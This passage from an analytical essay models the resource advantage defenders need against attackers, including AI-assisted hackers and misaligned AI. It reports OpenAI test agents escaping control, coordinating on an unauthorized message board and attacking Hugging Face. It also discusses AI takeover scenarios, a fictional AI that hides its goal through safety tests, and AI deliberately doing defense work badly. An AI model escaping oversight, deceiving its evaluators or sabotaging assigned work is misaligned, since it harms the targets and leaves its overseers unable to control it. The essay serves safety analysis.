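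Zhuo and colleagues assume an attacker who wants as much money as possible and doesn't care which victims it comes from. This is the count objective with many strikes, where minor targets add to the resources a defender needs. If Zhuo and colleagues are right, more defenders will end up in this position without changing anything themselves.

The argument is weakest on the costs other than the break-in itself. Criminals still have to turn stolen data into money, negotiate ransoms and avoid arrest, and those jobs may not become cheaper as quickly. Thousands of attempts also give defenders many chances to notice a new method and block it everywhere. Zhuo and colleagues reply in part that agents can vary their methods from one victim to the next, which would make a shared defense less useful.

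The AI-assisted attacks that have made international news so far have hit large institutions. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) lists the Canadian government, the European Commission and a UK government department among recent targets. This pattern is weak evidence against the paper, because a break-in at a small accounting firm would rarely be reported abroad.

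Zhuo and colleagues conclude that defenders should build attacking agents themselves, keep them inside closely monitored test networks, and use what they learn to train purely defensive ones. This would give defenders a form of warning, which in the earlier models is especially valuable to a strong defender. But a leak would give attackers the tools the defenders had built.

### Seven hundred agents against one company

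In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped its control and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate: two from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research. They published their findings on August 26 in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

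About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not authorized, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The agents were trying to find a way past a hacking test.

More than half of the agents therefore struck the same target. In a Blotto game, one commander decides where to concentrate the attacking force. Here the agents concentrated by exchanging messages, and no person ordered the attack. But 700 agents aren't necessarily 700 times as strong as one, because most may have added very little if they were all trying the same few ideas.

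The attack also fits poorly with the deterrence models, because the agents were using OpenAI's computers and had no budget of their own to protect. Hugging Face could hardly have predicted the attack by asking who would profit from harming it.

#### A late alarm

The period that Wijk and colleagues examined ended on July 13. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and OpenAI found on July 20 that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to OpenAI's technical report. OpenAI was best placed to stop the attack because it could have shut the agents down, but it made the connection a week too late.

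Software defenders can easily learn of an attack too late to stop it, like the reserve in the earlier example. GPT-6.2 Astra's median time to take over the simulated company was 15.4 hours, so an attack could finish before a security team that reviews its alerts once a day sees any of them. A late alarm is still useful if it lets defenders stop the intruder from moving on to other targets or keeping its access for months.

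### Missing budgets and missing attacks

Nobody can calculate the ratio of attackers' to defenders' resources from these cases. DARPA published what its finalists spent on computing, but Glasswing's partners have not published what they spend on security. The $168 for a simulated break-in covers only the use of the model. Attackers don't report their budgets, and even estimates of how many attackers there are can be badly wrong. Before the outside review, only one or two agents seemed to have attacked Hugging Face.

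It is also unclear whether the required advantage grows with the number of targets. Glasswing covers hundreds of projects, but it wasn't designed to compare organizations with similar budgets and different numbers of systems to protect.

Attacks that nobody noticed are missing too. If outsiders learn about only one in ten of the flaws that attackers use, then VulnCheck's count of two exploited flaws out of 442 would imply a true number of about 20. Those who find the most valuable flaws, such as intelligence agencies, probably take the most care to hide that they use them.

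Failed attacks are just as important, because a success rate can't be calculated without them. AISI counts every completed run, but in the real world victims mostly report successful attacks. Suppose an industry knows of 50 break-ins in a year. If attackers made 60 attempts, they succeeded 83 percent of the time, and under the lottery rule the defenders had only a fifth of the attackers' resources at each target. If attackers made 60,000 attempts, the defenders had 1,199 times the attackers' resources at each target.

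## Expert argument: aligned AI defending against misaligned AI

Suppose that 90 percent of the world's AI computing power runs aligned systems, which act as their operators intend, and the other 10 percent runs misaligned systems, which pursue goals nobody gave them. If the misaligned systems attacked power grids, hospitals, banks and governments, the aligned systems might be able to protect these targets, or a 9-to-1 advantage in computing power might be far too small.

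Nobody has observed a contest between aligned and misaligned AI. The arguments about it come mostly from essays and online discussions, and their writers often say they are unsure. In *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, Barten and Martin (2025) conclude that the balance between offense and defense remains uncertain, and that AI could threaten human survival even if researchers solved technical alignment.

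### Turning shares into success rates

Suppose for now that computing power is the only resource. With average budgets and the winner-take-all rule, the earlier formulas give these results:

| Aligned share of computing power | Resource ratio D/A | Separate targets lost | Chance that all of 10 targets hold | Chance that all of 100 targets hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 50% | 5% | 0.5% |
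| 90% | 9 | 5.6% | 45% | 4.5% |
| 98% | 49 | 1% | 90% | 24.5% |
| 99.8% | 499 | 0.1% | 99% | 90% |

With a 90 percent majority, aligned AI can protect separate targets fairly well, but a system that needs all 100 of its parts would fail more than 19 times out of 20. A defender with a 99.8 percent share has ten times the advantage of one with 98 percent. Because those figures look so similar, the misaligned share is easier to reason about. For the defender to have a 90 percent chance of holding every target, the misaligned share can be no more than about 2 percent with ten targets and 0.2 percent with 100.

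Other assumptions change these figures. Under the lottery rule, a defender with 90 percent of the resources would hold 90 percent of the targets on average, but if there were ten targets, it would hold all of them only 35 percent of the time.

Under hard budgets and the winner-take-all rule, a defender with a 91 percent share can fully cover ten targets. Computing power is a hard budget in one sense, since nobody can save unused chip time. But an attacker can save what the chips produce, such as stolen passwords and undisclosed software flaws, and use it all in one strike. The average-budget figures therefore seem more accurate for a patient attacker.

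### One success against many defenses

Barten and Martin start from the weakest-link problem, which they call "many-to-one." They believe it is why attackers have often won in the past.

Barten and Martin apply the same reasoning to whole fields of activity, such as biology, software and persuasion. If attackers can win in one field, and winning there is enough to take over the world, then good defenses in the other fields don't help. They call this the "single domain theorem." It is true almost by definition, so the disagreement is over whether any field meets the condition. They rate biology as strongly favoring attackers at present and software as moderately favoring them, and describe these ratings as speculative.

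Even the rating for software is disputed. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) reports that scholars have argued for decades over whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in software, and that they appear to lean toward attackers. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, expects AI to affect the balance more directly in software than elsewhere, because AI is itself a digital technology.

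Barten and Martin propose answering the many-to-one problem with several imperfect layers of defense, so that one layer catches what another misses. They imagine an AI system called LogiCore-7 that passes its safety tests while hiding a goal of controlling its network. It copies itself into other systems and breaks into warehouse controls. Network monitors detect the unusual traffic, a separate monitor detects the extra computing, and the operators isolate the system in time. The story illustrates the idea, but because it is invented, it isn't evidence that the defense would work.

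An attacker must get through every layer in a domain but needs to succeed in only one domain. Suppose an attacker can try once in each of five domains, each domain has three independent layers, and each layer misses 20 percent of attacks. An attack in one domain gets through all three layers 0.8 percent of the time, and the chance of at least one success in the five domains is about 4 percent. If one domain has only a single layer, the chance rises to 23 percent. Adding a fourth layer to each of the other domains would lower it only to about 20.5 percent, so the defender should strengthen the weak domain first.

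### Whether weaker AI can defend against stronger AI

*An AI defense-offense symmetry thesis* argues that defensive AI needs broadly all the capabilities of the misaligned AI it defends against. This would apply to any defense meant to last indefinitely without harming humanity's future. The defender may need more or less of each capability than the attacker has, and may also need other capabilities.

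One reason is that both sides have to understand the same systems. A person who can't find the flaws in an operating system can't attack or fix it well, and former criminal hackers often make good security staff. Another reason is that a conflict that is uneven overall can include evenly matched fights. An army may be far larger than a guerrilla force, but when two patrols meet, soldiers on both sides need to shoot accurately.

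If the thesis is right, computing power can't make up for a missing capability. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, including ten that only the most advanced AI model can find. A defender with 99 percent of the computing power but a weaker model can fix at most 90 flaws. An attacker with the advanced model can still find the other ten.

The essay describes the thesis as not well argued for and possibly too strong, and it also gives the main counterargument. An attacker has to show that one flaw exists, while a defender has to show that none do, but sometimes a general method can do this without finding the flaws one by one. For instance, programmers can write software along with a mathematical proof that rules out whole categories of error, which takes very different skills from hacking. In the example with ten hidden flaws, a proof that ruled out eight of them would help even if the defender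 never learned what they were.

General measures of this kind weaken the thesis most in software, where a proof can cover every copy of a program. They help less with people, because no proof about a bank's computers prevents an employee from believing a convincing lie. A defender may need an AI system that is good at deception to recognize such a lie.

The thesis also implies that people must build aligned systems capable of causing a catastrophe to stop misaligned systems from causing one. If the builders wrongly believed such a system was aligned, their strongest defender would be on the attacking side.

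### Whether aligned systems will be there in time

In *What's the problem & Why work on it now?* (revised 2024), Steven Byrnes responds to the claim that good AGIs will stop bad ones. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a system that can work things out and get things done about as broadly as people can. He first objects that if nobody has learned to control such systems, there may be a period when every AGI is misaligned.

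Byrnes also argues that misaligned systems have options that aligned ones lack. They can steal, lie, and cause blackouts or wars, and they don't have to reconcile the wishes of many different people. Their opponents also may not know there is a conflict. He points out that when Cortés landed in Yucatán, the native population outnumbered his men by 5,000 to one, yet Cortés ended up in control.

Under the formulas, a defender with a 5,000-to-1 advantage would have a 90 percent chance of holding all of 1,000 targets. The comparison shows that a count of people can be a very poor measure of strength. Cortés gained local allies, so part of the majority soon fought on his side. Misaligned AI could gain resources in the same way. If it seized one ninth of the aligned systems' computing power, the aligned share would fall from 90 to 80 percent and the ratio from 9 to 4. The defender would then lose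 12.5 percent of separate targets, and a ten-target system would hold only 20 percent of the time.

#### The case for defensive acceleration

Supporters of defensive acceleration want people to develop protective technologies early, so that the world is harder to attack by the time dangerous AI arrives. One supporter is Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. His *My response to AI 2027* (2025) discusses a scenario in which superhuman AI leads to either utopia or human extinction by 2030.

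Kokotajlo (2025), who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, quotes and answers many of Buterin's claims in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*. Buterin argues that if the strongest AI could cover the land with factories by 2030, the second strongest could fit buildings with sensors, lamps and filters to protect against disease. He doubts that a biological attack would kill everyone cleanly, and thinks surviving in bad shape is a much easier goal than winning outright.

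Kokotajlo agrees that a rival aligned system could block any particular plan, and that a real conflict would probably be messier than his scenario. But he expects a few companies to hold most of the power by then, perhaps with no aligned rival left. He also thinks a six-month lead for the misaligned side would probably be too much to overcome. Tom Davidson replies in the same discussion that six months matters little if the physical construction needed for a takeover takes years.

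The numbers depend on what a lead provides. Suppose newer models get twice as much out of the same chips every six months. A defender six months behind with 90 percent of the chips would have an effective ratio of 4.5 instead of 9, and would lose 11 percent of separate targets, which is worse but manageable. If the lead gave the attacker a method the defender couldn't recognize, the ratio would be of little use for predicting the result.

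#### Defenses built by the systems they guard against

Abram Demski raises a different problem in the discussion. In Kokotajlo's scenario, all the best AI systems belong to one misaligned coalition. People would depend on those systems to design their defenses, and the systems could simply do that work badly.

Davidson suggests that the company test its AI by asking it for the 50 most promising defenses, asking human experts separately, and being suspicious if the AI missed a good idea. Kokotajlo doubts that an omission would convince enough people. He compares it to a company neglecting reforms its critics want, where observers can always disagree about whether the neglect is sinister or just a different judgment. Lukas Finnveden thinks the test could have a substantial effect if the whole company supported it. Its effectiveness therefore depends on how much the company's leaders already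 distrust the AI, and in Kokotajlo's scenario they trust it.

Similar training could also make many systems fail together. Suppose ten models each run a tenth of the world's AI computing power, and each has a 10 percent chance of being misaligned. If those chances are independent, the misaligned models hold a majority only about once in 7,000 cases. If instead all ten share the same flaw or none has it, there is a 10 percent chance that every model is misaligned. The average aligned share is 90 percent in both cases. Demski sees reason to expect shared flaws, because companies train their models with similar methods and data.

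### What the history of war can tell us

Maxwell Tabarrok has argued that the balance between attack and defense rarely changes, even when technology changes a great deal. Part of his evidence is that the worldwide rate of deaths in war shows no clear trend over several centuries of new weapons. He suggests the balance is stable because attackers usually have to defend themselves too. A state that invents a better weapon soon needs protection against it, since its rivals will copy it.

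O'Keefe, in *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*, replies that death rates don't measure the balance directly. Strong defenses can prolong a war and increase deaths, as in the First World War. He also notes that four countries now control about 30 percent of the world's land, which suggests that conquest has been common over the long run.

His strongest objection is that even a brief shift in the balance could do permanent harm, because a conquered people gains nothing when the balance returns to normal. Suppose the aligned share of computing power is 99.8 percent for ten years, except for one month when it falls to 50 percent. The average is still about 99.4 percent. But in that month, a system that needs all 100 of its targets would have a 0.5 percent chance of surviving an all-out attack, and the high share in the other 119 months couldn't make up for a permanent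 loss.

O'Keefe also questions whether misaligned AI would need to defend itself against its own weapons. A state that poisoned the air would kill its own citizens, but machines that no longer needed human workers might be unaffected. In that case, Tabarrok's explanation for past stability would not apply. His evidence still counts against assuming that every new technology will favor attackers, but it comes entirely from conflicts between groups of people who needed the same air and food.

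### Resources that the share leaves out

A defender can't use all its computing power for defense, because hospitals, banks and ordinary customers need some of it. Suppose the aligned side has 90 percent of the computing power but can spare only a tenth of that, while the misaligned side uses everything it has. The ratio of defending to attacking computing power is then 0.9, and the defender loses 55 percent of separate targets.

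Attackers face limits too, because a misaligned system that suddenly stopped doing its assigned work would attract attention. If it could secretly use only a twentieth of its computing power, the effective ratio would rise to 18, and the defender would lose less than 3 percent of the targets. A ten-target system would hold 72 percent of the time. But an attacker could stay hidden until the last moment and then use everything at once. A 90 percent share can be reassuring or nearly useless depending on these two fractions, which nobody knows.

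#### What the law allows

Barten and Martin point out that an aligned AI generally has to obey the law, because its owners are liable for what it does. A private security firm's AI could protect its clients' systems but might have few legal powers beyond them. A police AI could act only within its territory and only after someone broke the law. An army's AI could act abroad but would risk starting a war.

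A misaligned AI faces none of these limits. It can spread to computers it has broken into and pay people with stolen money. But the defender has some advantages too, including public trust, legal access to money and help from the authorities.

The defender may also need the owner's consent to shut a system down. If a system has escaped its owner's control, the owner will probably agree to shut it down. But the owner may not believe that the system is dangerous, or may want it to take over. In that case the defender may have to wait until the system does something illegal. Even a willing owner can act too late, as OpenAI did when its agents attacked Hugging Face.

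#### Protecting targets or removing attackers

Buterin prefers defenses that make potential victims harder to harm, which he compares to armoring sheep instead of hunting wolves. He worries that a powerful AI could use a worldwide surveillance system for its own ends. Kokotajlo agrees that armor is better where it works, but notes that societies deal with murder by catching murderers, because giving everyone body armor isn't practical. Thiessen argues in *Michael Thiessen's Shortform* that an AI guarding a house can't just wait for an attack, because an attacker could cut off the power from elsewhere. To be sure of protecting the house, he argues, the AI would have to monitor and control a far larger area.

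In the formulas, halving the attacker's resources helps the defender as much as doubling its own. Hunting for the attacker's computing power may be practical because there are relatively few places to look. *Introducing Plan A*, which describes a possible agreement between the United States and China to control AI chips, says that most of the chips are in giant data centers that are hard to hide. Inspectors could find these buildings fairly easily, but they would also have to find out whether a model running inside is misaligned, which even the owner may not know.

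#### Whether the attackers would cooperate

In the formulas, the misaligned minority is a single attacker. Finnveden expects that several misaligned superintelligences would cooperate against humanity and divide the gains if there were no aligned one to oppose them. Another participant in the discussion suggests that one of them might get a better deal by helping people defeat the others. Thane Ruthenis answers that people could neither verify nor enforce such a deal, and that the AI would betray them once they were no longer useful.

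Less capable systems might be easier to divide, but they can still be dangerous in large numbers. *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* argues that AI systems no smarter than people could outnumber them and control more resources. Those systems would then be the majority, and the formulas would have to start from their share.

### How many failures would be enough

The many-to-one argument is strongest if civilization is a single system that needs all its parts. The relevant count is then the separate ways to bring it down, which could be far fewer than the number of hospitals or banks. The table uses Kovenock and Roberson's effective number of targets, which counts a group of targets as a fraction of one target if the attacker has to defeat every member.

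| What a takeover requires | Effective number of targets | Chance of preventing it with a 90% share | Share needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defeating any one of 100 systems | 100 | 4.5% | 99.8% |
| Defeating any one of 5 systems | 5 | 72% | 96.2% |
| Defeating all 3 systems in any one of 5 groups | 1.7 | 91% | 89.3% |
| Defeating all of 100 systems | 0.01 | 99.9% | 4.8% |

Two people could therefore agree on the computing shares and the formulas but reach opposite conclusions because they picture civilization differently. The third row shows how much backups can help. If every route to takeover required defeating three separate systems instead of one, a 90 percent share of computing would be slightly more than enough for a 90 percent chance of preventing takeover.

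Most attacks on banks and hospitals seem closer to the count objective, since a hospital under attack can usually send its patients to another. But a thousand hospitals on one power grid share a single point of failure. That matters less if engineers can restore power before the hospitals' generators run out of fuel.

The harm from a given loss rate also depends on how quickly targets can be repaired. If an attacker disables 5.6 percent of the working targets each month and repairs take a week, about 1.3 percent of targets are out of action at any time. If repairs take six months, about 25 percent are. Computer files can be restored from a backup, but people killed in a pandemic can't be brought back, so an attacker's success rate that is tolerable in cybersecurity can be disastrous in biosecurity.

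Even a pandemic isn't strictly a weakest-link problem, because defenders can stop one without protecting every building. If each infected person would infect three others, a disease dies out once filters, vaccines and other measures prevent more than two-thirds of infections. This supports Buterin's hope that widespread but imperfect protection could work. Byrnes, however, thinks a capable attacker could release many diseases at once, and defenses that can stop one might not stop them all.

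Governments are the hardest case, because an attacker may not have to defeat them. In Kokotajlo's scenario, the misaligned AI gains the trust of the company that built it and of the US government, which then give it power willingly. If one official can hand over control of the army, the attacker only has to persuade that official, however well everyone else resists persuasion. Requiring separate approval from a legislature, a court and the military would force the attacker to deceive all three, but this protection would be much weaker if they all relied on the same AI system for advice.
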